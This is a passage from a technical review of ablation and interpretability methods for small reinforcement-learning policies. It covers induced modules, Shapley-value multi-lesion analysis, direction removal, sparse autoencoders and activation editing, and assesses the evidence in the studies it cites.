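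Soligo and colleagues first ran the algorithm without the input neurons, then added each input to the group with which it had the strongest connections. Next, they merged neighbouring groups as long as this raised the sum of two scores. The first is isolation:

$$I(C) = \frac{W_\text{int}}{W_\text{int} + W_\text{ext}}$$

$W_\text{int}$ is the total strength of the connections inside group $C$, and $W_\text{ext}$ is the total strength of those that cross its boundary. They averaged the score over the groups and assigned 0 to a division with only one group, because putting every neuron in one group would otherwise give a perfect score.

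The second score compares the division with one based on activity. The researchers recorded every neuron over 10,000 episodes, calculated the correlation between each pair and ran the Louvain algorithm on the correlations. They measured the agreement between the two divisions with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the divisions are identical and averages 0 when they agree only by chance.

Across the three games, with ten training runs for each, a stronger penalty raised both scores:

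| Strength of penalty ($\lambda$) | Isolation | Agreement with activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The merging step chooses groups partly by these scores, so high values don't independently confirm that the modules are real. The increase is more informative because the researchers applied the same procedure at every penalty strength. Under a weak penalty, neurons with strong connections to each other often weren't active together.

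In both obstacle games, the strongest penalties produced completely separate modules, one for each axis of movement. In Go-to-Key, both modules still used the input that identifies the correct key, which the agent needs whichever way it moves.

### Forcing a module to −50 and reversing its signs

To test what the modules did, Soligo and colleagues changed every parameter in one module and let the agent play for 10,000 episodes. They either set the parameters to −50 (negative saturation) or reversed their signs (negation).

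Setting a module to −50 reduced the share of forward and backward moves by 83% in a 3D policy, and the share of up and down moves by 95% in a Go-to-Key policy. In a Go-to-Key policy with a weaker penalty, it reduced up and down moves by 91% when they changed one module, but left and right moves by only 42% when they changed the other. The table shows the shares and returns behind these figures. (The percentages calculated from the shares differ from the published ones by up to two points.)

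| Policy | Module | Its share of moves: intact / −50 / reversed | Return: intact / −50 / reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D obstacles, $\lambda$ = 0.06 | Forward/backward | 36% / 6% / 84% | 0.77 / 0.40 / 0.14 |
| Go-to-Key, $\lambda$ = 0.12 | Up/down | 51% / 2% / 99% | 0.94 / 0.35 / 0.14 |
| Go-to-Key, $\lambda$ = 0.02 | Up/down | 50% / 5% / 78% | 0.99 / 0.40 / 0.57 |
| Go-to-Key, $\lambda$ = 0.02 | Left/right | 50% / 28% / 18% | 0.99 / 0.16 / 0.49 |

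The researchers changed seven modules in this way across the three policies, and each time, the share of moves along that module's axis fell. The modules affect different axes, which is a much more specific effect than a drop in return.

However, the size of the effect is hard to interpret because damaged agents play much longer episodes. The average length can be calculated from the published counts, since every move either ends the episode or continues it. The intact Go-to-Key agent with the stronger penalty made about 2.6 moves per episode, 1.3 of them up or down. With its up/down module at −50, it made about 54 moves per episode, still with 1.3 up or down. The 95% fall in the share of up and down moves came almost entirely from extra left and right moves. In the 3D policy, forward and backward moves rose from 0.9 to 1.6 per episode, although their share of all moves fell by 83%.

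The agent probably spent most of those extra moves stuck somewhere. An agent that needs to go up but can't may move left and right until time runs out, which would fit Soligo and colleagues' explanation. But an agent with a constant bias toward moving left could also spend the episode against a wall, and its share of up and down moves would fall just as far. Measuring the effect as a change in the log-odds of vertical versus horizontal moves on fixed inputs would avoid this problem. The study also lacks a control that removes random groups of the same size.

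### Why neither change is removal

Zero ablation of a completely separate module would leave the logits for up and down at 0, and the agent would still choose those moves whenever the other logits were low. Setting the parameters to −50 is meant to prevent this. If a move has a logit of −50 and another has a logit of 0, the first has a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10²¹.

This intervention deletes information but also pushes strongly against the module's actions, so it resembles the forced activations of Li and colleagues more than removal. Some of the specificity also comes from the test itself, because the modules include output neurons. If an output's own bias becomes −50, the agent will tend to avoid that action whatever the module's hidden neurons normally do.

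A weight of −50 also does not reliably turn a module off. The inputs are relative positions, which can be negative, and a negative input multiplied by −50 gives a large positive number. This may be why the agents still occasionally moved along the affected axis.

Reversing the signs of a module's weights keeps their sizes but changes what the module computes. These policies have three layers of weights, so if their neurons used tanh and had no biases, reversing the signs in all three layers would exactly reverse the output. A module that normally moved the agent towards the goal would then move it away. With ReLU neurons, the effect would be less regular, because active neurons might become inactive and inactive ones active.

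In the Go-to-Key policy with the stronger penalty, the ratio of successful to failed outcomes for up and down moves was 37:1 before any change. Saturating the up/down module at −50 lowered the ratio to 9:1, and reversing the module's signs lowered it to 1:103. Soligo and colleagues conclude that saturation mainly suppresses movement along an axis, while sign reversal makes the agent move incorrectly.

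Most of the failures in the last ratio were probably timeouts rather than trips to the wrong key. An episode that reaches the 100-move limit counts as a failure, so if every episode timed out, 1% of moves would end in failure. With the signs reversed, 1.03% of up and down moves ended in failure, which suggests that the agent mostly moved up and down without reaching a key.

Negation did more damage than saturation in the two policies with stronger penalties, but less in the third, where returns were 0.57 and 0.49 after negation and 0.40 and 0.16 after saturation. When modules share many connections, reversing one doesn't simply reverse its behaviour.

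### The cost of separate modules

At the penalty where modules first appeared, the average return was 11.4% lower in Dynamic Obstacles, 12.5% lower in the 3D version and 0.8% lower in Go-to-Key. Training took 17% longer. But the policies had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters, which makes them easier to inspect and reduces the compute needed to run them.

These figures understate how much performance was lost in getting the clearest results. Modules emerged at a $\lambda$ of about 0.04 in the 3D game and 0.02 in Go-to-Key, but the policies behind the 83% and 95% reductions used 0.06 and 0.12. In Go-to-Key, the policy with weaker separation had a return of 0.99, while the one with stronger separation had a return of 0.94.

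Performance dropped more in the obstacle games, probably because the two axes aren't independent there. An obstacle directly above the agent is a reason to move left or right, so a good policy has to pass information between the axes. As the penalty increased, the policies relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles' positions. The modules separated partly because the policies ignored information that would have required connections between them.

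All of these policies are tiny, and the tasks suit the method because the observations give each axis its own coordinates and each action moves the agent along one axis. A policy that takes images as input first has to work out where things are, and the neurons that do this would be used for movement in every direction.

### What induced modules say about ordinary policies

A modular policy proves that a network can solve the task with separate groups for each axis, but not that a policy trained without the penalty does so. The trend with $\lambda$ suggests that it doesn't, since isolation and agreement with activity were lowest under the weakest penalty, and modules were much less isolated still in policies with no penalty.

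But some features of a solution come from the task and can appear without any penalty. Hod and colleagues trained classifiers to add two digits shown side by side, and almost every cluster in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image. The Sokoban agent developed channels for individual directions under ordinary training. The task also shaped Soligo and colleagues' Pong policies, which had only one module, as expected for a paddle that moves along one axis. The sparse network made it easy to see a strong connection from the opponent's position. The opponent in this version follows the ball, so the agent could use the opponent's position in place of the ball's. Another group had already found that Pong agents with a different design relied on the opponent in the same way. When Soligo and colleagues retrained their policies without that input, performance fell only slightly.

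Penalized policies are therefore useful for forming hypotheses about policies trained without the penalty. To test these hypotheses, researchers could run the merged Louvain method on the unpenalized policies and remove each module by mean ablation on stored observations. If an up/down module exists, removing it should change the log-odds between up and down much more than the log-odds between left and right. This difference should also be larger than when removing random groups with the same number of neurons in each layer and the same total connection strength.

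## Removing several groups at once

Most of the experiments so far measured the effect of removing one group of neurons at a time, restoring each group before removing the next. The results can be misleading if groups substitute for or counteract each other, because the effect of removing one group then depends on which others are intact.

### Backups and brakes

Suppose a policy has two groups of neurons, either of which can steer a robot around a bend. Removing one group leaves the return at 100 because the other can still steer, but removing both reduces it to 0. An experimenter who tested each group separately would conclude that neither matters.

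This problem is also common outside machine learning. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) note that biologists have mostly disrupted one element of a system at a time, often with little visible effect.

Opposing groups cause a different error. Suppose B pushes the robot off course and A cancels the push. Removing A alone ruins the return, so A seems essential, but removing both groups does no harm. Neuroscientists have seen a similar result in cats, called the Sprague effect. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) describes how damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision, and a second injury, to a midbrain structure on the other side, partly restores it.

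Zavaglia and colleagues warn that even a double dissociation can mislead. In a double dissociation, removing one part impairs only one ability and removing another part impairs only a different one. The CoinRun edits came close to this pattern. They showed that each feature mattered for its own hazard, but they did not show how much the agent could do with its other detectors.

### The Shapley value

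The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a way to divide a team's earnings among its members according to what each contributes. To apply it to a policy, let $v(S)$ be the return when only the groups in the set $S$ are intact. Start with every group removed and restore them one at a time in some order. Each group gets credit for the change in return when it comes back. Its Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders:

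$$\text{Sh}_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \Bigl[ v\bigl(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}\bigr) - v\bigl(S_i(R)\bigr) \Bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of groups, $R$ is one of the $n!$ orders, and $S_i(R)$ is the set of groups that come before group $i$ in that order.

The two interchangeable groups can be restored in only two orders. If A comes back first, the return rises from 0 to 100 and A gets a credit of 100. If A comes back second, the return is already 100 and A gets no credit. A's Shapley value is the average of these credits, 50, and B's is the same.

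Two groups with the same effect in every combination always have equal values, and a group that never changes the return has a value of 0. The values add up to $v(\text{all groups}) - v(\text{no groups})$ because the credits in each order add up to this difference. The sum equals the intact policy's return only if the return is 0 with every group removed. The Freeway agent, for example, still scored 21 with no active neurons.

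Ten groups can be removed in 3.6 million different orders, so researchers usually average the credits over a random sample of orders. The estimate is unbiased, and its typical error is the standard deviation of the credits divided by the square root of the number of orders sampled. In the example, A's credit is either 0 or 100, with a standard deviation of 50, so 1,000 random orders would give A's value with a typical error of about 1.6.

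### Measuring an interaction

Two groups that must work together also have Shapley values of 50 each, if the return is 100 with both and 0 otherwise. To distinguish them from interchangeable groups, researchers can calculate an interaction term:

$$I_{AB} = \text{Sh}_{(AB)} - \text{Sh}_{A \mid B \text{ removed}} - \text{Sh}_{B \mid A \text{ removed}}$$

The first term is the value of A and B treated as a single group, and the other two are the values of each when the other is missing. A negative result means the groups overlap, and a positive one means they contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions. When A and B are the only groups, the formula reduces to $v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{neither})$.

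The table compares the three cases.

| | Interchangeable | Both required | A cancels B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return with both | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Return with A only | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Return with B only | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Return with neither | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Cost of removing A alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of removing B alone | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, −50 |
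| Interaction | −100 | +100 | +100 |

In the last column, removing B alone has no effect, but B's Shapley value is −50 because B ruins the return when A has been removed.

### Agents produced by simulated evolution

Researchers developed these methods partly by damaging the networks of simple simulated agents. In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001) used simulated evolution to produce agents with recurrent networks that controlled how they navigated and searched for food. Such agents were convenient to study because experimenters could remove any combination of neurons and measure how well the agent still performed.

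In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin introduced an algorithm that estimates each element's contribution from a small set of lesions and predicts the system's performance after other lesions, including those of several elements. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) concluded that analyzing even simple neural systems requires multiple lesions, and questioned the single-lesion method that neuroscientists traditionally used.

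*Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (2004) introduced the Shapley value to this line of work, testing it on a neurophysiological model and on data from experiments that temporarily switched off parts of a nervous system. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues then applied it to neurocontrollers, the networks that control agents, in *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006).

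### A small network that plays Space Invaders

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compares single and multiple removals in a network that plays the Atari game Space Invaders. The network has 19 neurons and 51 connections. A separate network compresses each screen to six numbers. The playing network receives the numbers for two screens, so that its input shows which way the laser shots are moving, and selects one of six actions.

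An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produced this policy, rather than gradient-based reinforcement learning. NEAT repeatedly changes and recombines the wiring and weights of a population of networks and keeps the ones with the highest scores. The resulting networks can be irregular. In this one, the output neuron node 0 has a connection to itself, which an ordinary layered policy would not have.

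The network was a weak player, with a mean score of 337 compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for a human player. It scored 175 when noise replaced the game screen, so it did use the screen. Fakhar and Hilgetag had selected it because it scored 1,300 during evolution, but much of that score must have been luck.

They first removed the neurons one at a time and ran 512 trials of 16 games for each. Two of the input neurons mattered most. Removing either of two other neurons raised the score, as some removals did in the cart-pole swing-up agent. Removing node 0 and all 11 of its connections did little. They then cut the connections one at a time, and cutting node 0's connection to itself did the most damage, more than cutting all 11 of its connections at once.

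The Shapley analysis used 1,000 sampled orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections. This required about 70,000 damaged versions of the network, each playing 16 games. Node 0 now ranked first among the neurons, and its self-connection first among the connections. The connection from input node −4 to node 0 had a large negative value, although cutting it alone had made no particular difference.

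Fakhar and Hilgetag then traced the cause to node 0, which stands for "no action". Node −4 excites node 0, while node 0's negative self-connection limits its activity. Without the self-connection, node 0's activity exceeds that of the other outputs too often, and the agent does nothing while the aliens shoot at it. Cutting the connection from node −4 as well restores the score, because nothing then drives node 0. These two connections match the last column of the table, with the self-connection as A and the connection from node −4 as B. Their interaction was strongly positive, as expected from that column. Evolution had evidently compensated for the harmful connection from node −4 by adding the self-connection instead of deleting the harmful one.

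This explanation fits the values of the connections better than the value of node 0. Removing node 0 always cuts both connections, yet removing it from the intact network changed little. Its high Shapley value must therefore come from states in which other neurons are missing too. Fakhar and Hilgetag call the single-removal ranking biased, but for node 0 the two rankings measure different things. A single removal measures whether the otherwise intact network depends on the neuron, while the Shapley value measures how much the neuron contributes on average across damaged networks.

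They also measured how much each single removal changed the correlations between neurons. The removals that changed the correlations most also tended to lower the score most, but the changes in correlation had no relation to the Shapley values. The agreement with the score can give false confidence in the single-removal ranking, because both measurements came from the same single removals and could miss a part whose importance appears only when another part is gone.

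### Removing transistors from a processor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) partly motivated Fakhar and Hilgetag's work. It tested neuroscience methods on a machine that engineers already understand. Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. They did not test play because the simulation was too slow and lacked the hardware for a player's controls.

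Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 affected some games but not others. Some were necessary for only one game, so an experimenter might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording describe this finding as "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game. Losing an operation doesn't affect a game that happens not to use it while starting up.

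Removing several transistors at once would not solve this problem. If a game needs all 1,560 of the transistors that stopped every game, restoring one of them can start the game only if the other 1,559 are already in place. If the transistors are restored in random order, the probability of this is 1 in 1,560. Each would have the same Shapley value, at most 0.06% of the total, whether it belonged to an adder or to the clock. Jonas and Kording suggest the better remedy of testing behaviours that require only one kind of operation. If the processor could repeat the same calculation at every step, removing transistors would reveal more about what they do.

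Merel and colleagues replied to this criticism when they introduced their virtual rodent. They called the supposed failure of neuroscience methods on artificial systems "partly a misdirection", because neuroscientists developed the methods to study sensation and movement in brains, often with brain-like architectures in mind. A network that controls a body should therefore be a fairer test than a processor. They also knew how they had trained each part, so they could check their conclusions against the known roles of the core (predicting reward) and the policy layers (producing movement).

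The reply has some merit, because almost half the processor's transistors are indispensable, whereas trained policies often perform almost as well with a few neurons missing. But this tolerance makes redundancy a bigger problem in policies than in processors, which the reply doesn't address. Recovering two broad roles that the designers built in is also much easier than finding out what a group of neurons does when nobody assigned it a role.

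### When a joint removal erases a distinction

Removing several groups can also make a policy treat two different situations alike. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) derives the conditions for this in a network whose decision depends on the sign of a sum. A low-rank ablation deletes a few directions of activity from a component's output instead of whole neurons, but the algebra is the same for groups of neurons at a linear readout.

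Suppose a policy steers left when its output is positive and right when it is negative. The output is +5 on a left bend and −3 on a right bend, with an average $\bar s$ of +1. Now remove a set of groups whose average contribution to the two outputs is $\bar q$. Let $\Psi$ be the part of the difference between the two outputs that comes from the rest of the network. The new outputs are

$$\text{left bend: } \bar s - \bar q + \tfrac{1}{2}\Psi \qquad\qquad \text{right bend: } \bar s - \bar q - \tfrac{1}{2}\Psi$$

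If the removed groups produced the whole difference, $\Psi$ is 0 and the policy no longer distinguishes the bends. Khemais calls this a conditional collapse when $\bar q$ is also 0, so that both outputs equal $\bar s$. For example, if the groups contributed +4 on the left bend and −4 on the right, both outputs become +1. The policy then steers left every time, which is correct on the left bend and wrong on the right.

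The average contribution $\bar q$ is the part of the groups' contribution that is the same for both inputs, and it can reverse the outcome of removing them. If the groups contributed +6 and −2, they still produced the whole difference of 8, but removing them makes both outputs −1, so the policy always steers right. The groups carried the entire distinction between left and right, but an experimenter might conclude from this result that they were responsible for left turns. Mean ablation over the two inputs would keep $\bar q$ and make both outputs +1.

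The theory also explains why single removals can miss a group that single replacements detect. For example, three groups might each contribute +1 on the left bend and −0.5 on the right, with a bias of +0.5. The output is then +3.5 on the left bend, where the policy steers left, and −1 on the right bend, where it steers right. Removing one group raises the right-bend output to only −0.5, so the policy still steers right. Replacing that group's contribution with its value from the left bend raises the output to +0.5, so the policy steers left. Removing all three groups leaves +0.5 on both bends. Replacement depends on how a group's contribution differs between the inputs, while removal depends on its size on one input, so neither result determines the other.

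Khemais tested the theory mainly on five small transformers, not on policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each transformer had to look up a symbol in a short list. A marker showed whether the query was plain or in a fixed code that the transformer had to reverse first. In one transformer, removing a single direction from one attention head made it decode almost everything. It wrongly decoded 93% of the plain queries and still answered 96.3% of the coded ones correctly. Removing part of the feed-forward component in the same layer as well reversed the failure instead of making it worse. The transformer then treated 97.7% of the coded queries as plain and answered 99.7% of the plain ones correctly.

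On the measured pairs of queries for this larger removal, $\bar q$ had a size of 6.3 and $\bar s$ only 4.2, so the average contribution was large enough to reverse the result. Another possible cause is that the components are not independent. The feed-forward component receives the attention head's output, so removing part of the head also changes what the feed-forward component contributes, which the formulas above ignore.

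Khemais measured how often the theory could guarantee a collapse across 39 sets of removed components, with 120 pairs of inputs for each. The condition that guarantees a collapse held in only 10% of cases, though a collapse occurred in 44.5%. The simple theory was less accurate when the components interacted more (rank correlation −0.83). A cutoff that seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 sets failed when Khemais tested it on all 39. The theory helps explain how a collapse can happen, but it can't yet reliably predict which removals will cause one.

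### Shapley values for a list of shifts

A return is a single number, so it does not show which way a group pushes the actions. The Shapley formula also works for a list of numbers, because it only adds, subtracts and averages. For the wire-loop policies, $v(S)$ could be the sideways and rotation outputs on all 24 images, with only the groups in $S$ intact. Each group would then have a signed average contribution to each of the 48 outputs. Reversing the signs would make these values comparable to the shifts that Lillian and colleagues recorded.

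Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues already calculated a contribution at every time step in their echo-state-network study. Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* to measure how much each region in a simulated brain network influenced every other region's activity over time.

With a linear readout, removing several groups together would be unnecessary, because each group adds its own term to the output whether or not the others are present. A group's Shapley value is therefore its single-removal shift with the sign reversed. Two groups can be interchangeable for the return even though removing either one clearly shifts the action. If each contributes +1 to the steering and the robot needs only +1 to clear the bend, removing either leaves the return at 100 but halves the steering. A fixed-input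 test would detect both groups without any joint removal.

Joint removals matter when the groups are in an earlier layer. Suppose A and B each send a signal to a later neuron that adds +1 to the steering if it receives one or both signals. On an image that activates both groups, removing either one alone causes no shift, but each has a Shapley value of +0.5. On another image that activates only A, the values are +1 for A and 0 for B. The Shapley values show that both groups push left, though B does so on only one of the images. Single removals miss B's effect because removing B alone causes no shift on either image.

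Researchers still have to choose what replaces the removed groups. As with single removals, using zeros would include constant offsets in the values, while using means would leave them out.

### The cost of testing combinations

Each group can be kept or removed, so $n$ groups have $2^n$ combinations. Ten groups have 1,024. Testing all of them on 24 images would take fewer than 25,000 passes through the network, which is very little computing for a network as small as a wire-loop policy. But 20 groups have about a million combinations, and 200 individual neurons have about $10^{60}$.

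Sampling random orders makes larger analyses possible, since each order of $n$ groups needs at most $n + 1$ versions of the network. A thousand orders of 200 neurons would need about 200,000 versions. That is manageable with stored observations, but playing 16 episodes with each version, as in the Space Invaders study, would take 3.2 million episodes. Zavaglia and colleagues consider sampling suitable for up to about 100 elements. The 2025 brain-network study used about 7 billion combinations of lesions.

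Measuring interactions between pairs takes more computation. The 51 connections in the Space Invaders network form 1,275 pairs, so Fakhar and Hilgetag reduced the number of sampled orders from 1,000 to 100. They also looked for restored performance only among pairs whose interaction was more than two standard deviations from the mean, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. The number of pairs they found with restored performance therefore depends partly on the cutoff, although they could directly check the mechanism behind the strongest pair.

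Another way to save runs is to predict the results of combinations that nobody has tested. Zavaglia and colleagues had to do this with stroke patients, whose injuries they could not choose. They divided each half of the brain into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations for each half, but had only 77 patterns of damage for the left side and 72 for the right. They trained a model on these patterns to predict the results of the rest. In a study of redundancy, such a model may get the interactions between groups wrong. If it only added up the groups' separate effects, it would miss cases where two removals are harmless separately but disastrous together.

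### What an average over damaged networks leaves out

In a random order, a group is equally likely to be removed at any position. With ten groups, removing a group from the intact policy therefore gets only a tenth of the weight in its Shapley value. The other nine tenths go to removing it from networks that already lack at least one other group. Averaged over all orders, half of the other groups are already gone. Training never prepared the policy for most of these combinations of missing groups, and if the removed groups are set to zero, the return may depend mainly on the remaining biases, as it probably did in some of the Freeway tests.

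The average also hides differences between these states. A group that pushes left when a second group is intact and right when the second group is missing could have a Shapley value of zero. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that the value measures how much an element contributes but not what it computes. They used Shapley values to identify the important connections, but had to examine the neurons' activity to learn why those connections mattered.

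The values also depend on how the experimenter divides the network. In the earlier example, the two interchangeable groups, A and B, are each worth 50. If the experimenter splits B into two halves and either half can do B's job alone, there are three interchangeable groups and A's value falls to 33. If B's job requires both halves, A's value rises to 67. Nothing about A has changed, so the values for arbitrary blocks of neurons partly reflect where the experimenter drew the boundaries.

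A cheaper test that stays closer to the intact policy is to remove the groups in pairs and compare each joint shift with the sum of the two separate shifts:

$$s_{AB}(x) - s_A(x) - s_B(x)$$

Any nonzero value means the effect of removing one group depends on whether the other is also removed. Ten groups have only 45 pairs, and at most two groups are missing at a time. This test would find the interchangeable pair, but it could miss three groups that can each do the same job, because removing any two leaves the third.

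## Groups that mix several functions

Removing groups together shows how they depend on each other. Neurons within a single group can also do different things, so Lillian and colleagues wrote of a group's "average function." This average can hide differences between the neurons.

### Three neurons that steer

Suppose three neurons feed directly into a steering output, where positive values mean left. Neuron A has a readout weight of +0.5 and is active on left turns. Neuron B has a weight of −0.5 and is active on right turns. Neuron C has a weight of +0.5 and is active when there is an obstacle on the right. Each neuron's activity is 1 or 0, and the bias is 0. The table gives the intact output and how much zero-ablating each pair shifts it.

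| Image | Intact output | A and B removed | A and C removed | B and C removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Left turn, obstacle on right | +1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Right turn | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Right turn, obstacle on right | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Average | +0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Removing A and B gives an average shift of zero, even though the policy can no longer distinguish left turns from right turns. This average depends on the images chosen. If three quarters of them showed left turns, the average would be −0.25, and the pair would look like a weak "go left" group.

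Removing A and C takes away two of the policy's abilities, turning left and avoiding obstacles on the right. It looks like the loss of a single "go left" function because the removal never shifts the output to the left.

Mean ablation doesn't solve the problem. With A and C held at their means, the four shifts are 0, −0.5, +0.5 and 0, the same as from zero-ablating B and C. The shifts match because every image shows a turn, so B is active whenever A is not.

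### Smaller groups and better test images

Cancellation is the easiest of these problems to detect. The experimenter can report the shift on each image, or at least its root mean square, which is 0.5 for A and B. Removing smaller groups also reduces cancellation. If neurons of equal strength push left or right at random, the typical net effect of a group of $n$ neurons is $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the sum of the sizes of their separate effects, or 22% for a group of 20 and 45% for a group of five. But small groups can have effects too weak to measure, and redundancy can hide them entirely.

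When several causes shift the action in the same direction, the experimenter needs to split the group and also use images in which the causes vary independently. Removing C by itself isolates its effect, but if obstacles on the right appeared only on left turns, C would look like another left-turn neuron. In the four rows of the table, the turn and the obstacle vary independently. Ten such yes-or-no conditions would have 1,024 combinations, so the experimenter has to guess which ones matter.

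Neither remedy is enough when a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. A single concept can also be spread over many neurons, as *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) notes.

Suppose a left turn sets two neurons, P and Q, to 1, and an obstacle adds 1 to P and subtracts 1 from Q. The neurons have no ReLU, so their values can be negative. The readout weights are +0.4 for P and +0.2 for Q.

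| Image | P, Q | Intact output | P removed | Q removed | Left-turn direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 1, 1 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Obstacle | 1, −1 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Both | 2, 0 | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |

Testing left turns and obstacles separately would show that both neurons are mixed. Removing either or both of them can't eliminate the response to left turns and leave the response to obstacles intact, but the operation in the last column can.

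Norton reports that removing a layer's active neurons lowered the score to −21 even in a Pong agent with only one active neuron in that layer. Almost all the information about the screen that reached later layers had to pass through that neuron's activation, and there was no smaller group of neurons to test.

### Removing a direction

A feature can correspond to any direction in the space of a layer's activities, $h$, and not only to a single neuron. To remove a direction $v$ of length 1, researchers subtract the part of the activity that lies along it:

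$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Zero-ablating a neuron is the special case where $v$ points along that neuron's axis. In the last table, $v$ is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction in which a left turn moves P and Q. The CoinRun edits used the same formula.

At a linear readout with weights $w$, removing the direction $v$ shifts the output by $-(v \cdot h)(w \cdot v)$. This shift has a constant part and a varying part, as does the shift from removing a group of neurons. Researchers can avoid the constant part by setting $v \cdot h$ to its average instead of zero.

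The method worked perfectly for P and Q because the directions for left turns and obstacles are at right angles. A layer can't have more directions at right angles to each other than it has neurons. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some of their directions must overlap. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) explains that the resulting interference is tolerable if few features are active at once. It also points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, and P and Q are an example.

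Suppose two neurons represent three features with directions 120° apart. Removing the first feature's direction reduces the strength of each of the other two, measured along its own direction, from 1 to 0.75. Those two features then point in exactly opposite directions, so an image that contains both produces the same activity as one that contains neither.

### Sparse autoencoders

According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), research on superposition, including Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, led to the use of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features. An SAE is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero:

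$$a = \sigma(W_\text{enc}\, h + b_\text{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_\text{dec}\, a + b_\text{dec}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as the ReLU. Training reduces the squared error between $h$ and $\hat h$ plus a penalty on the size of $a$. Each $a_i$ is the activity of one feature, and column $d_i$ of $W_\text{dec}$ is that feature's direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removes a set of features $S$ by subtracting their contributions,

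$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} a_i\, d_i$$

and compares the result with removing the same number of random features.

This changes less than removing the whole direction does, because it has no effect when the feature is inactive. In the 120° example, one could use an SAE that had found the three features to remove the first without affecting images that contain only the second.

The SAE might not find the right features, though. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) notes that one feature may be split across several features in an SAE trained on the same layer from a different random seed. Removing only one of them would lead us to underestimate the whole feature's effect.

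A feature with a clear label may also have little effect on the output. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) judged a game-playing agent's features by their precision, the share of decisions with the feature active that also involved a given concept. Precision does not measure how a feature affects those decisions. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes testing whether a robot policy uses a feature by holding the feature's activity at a large value while the policy runs. This test has the same limits as forcing a single neuron to a high value.

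### Edits to Sokoban and quadrotor policies

Recent studies of policies trained by reinforcement learning have mostly added or changed activity instead of removing it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* added probe directions to a Sokoban agent's memory in levels that had a short and a long solution. At each square on the short route, the researchers added the probe direction for "never" (the agent will never step there or push a box from there). At the start of the long route, they added the probe direction for moving along it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

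| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe / random directions | Box's route: probe / random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The random directions were about the same size as the probe directions, and in most cases they still worked about 30% of the time. Their success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so a single random direction would have been a poor control. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

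Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Activation Editing*, edited a policy that flies eight quadrotors around obstacles in simulation. A classifier monitored a hidden layer for activity typical of the moments before a collision. When the classifier detected this activity, a second network replaced it with the activity predicted for a moment even closer to a collision, to make the policy react sooner. Across 2,600 situations in which the original policy had collided, total collisions fell by nearly 90%.

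The researchers chose situations where the original flight path led to a collision, so any change to the path would have prevented some of them. This edit also outperformed several others, which is better evidence. The researchers also found that edits had to preserve activity related to the robot's own motion, or the policy commanded manoeuvres that the robot couldn't perform. The layer was thus a mixed group, and replacing all of it disrupted functions unrelated to obstacles.

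Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, trained an SAE on a layer of 30 values in a quadrotor policy. They selected features whose activity correlated with measures of the behaviour they wanted to change. A second policy, also trained by reinforcement learning, then edited each selected feature at every step:

$$a_j' = m_j\, a_j + c_j$$

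The gain $m_j$ could range from 0.5 to 10 and the offset $c_j$ from −0.1 to 0.1. Setting both to zero would have removed the feature, but the gain's range excluded zero. The table shows two of the tasks, following a set speed and avoiding surveillance cameras, each tested in 1,000 environments.

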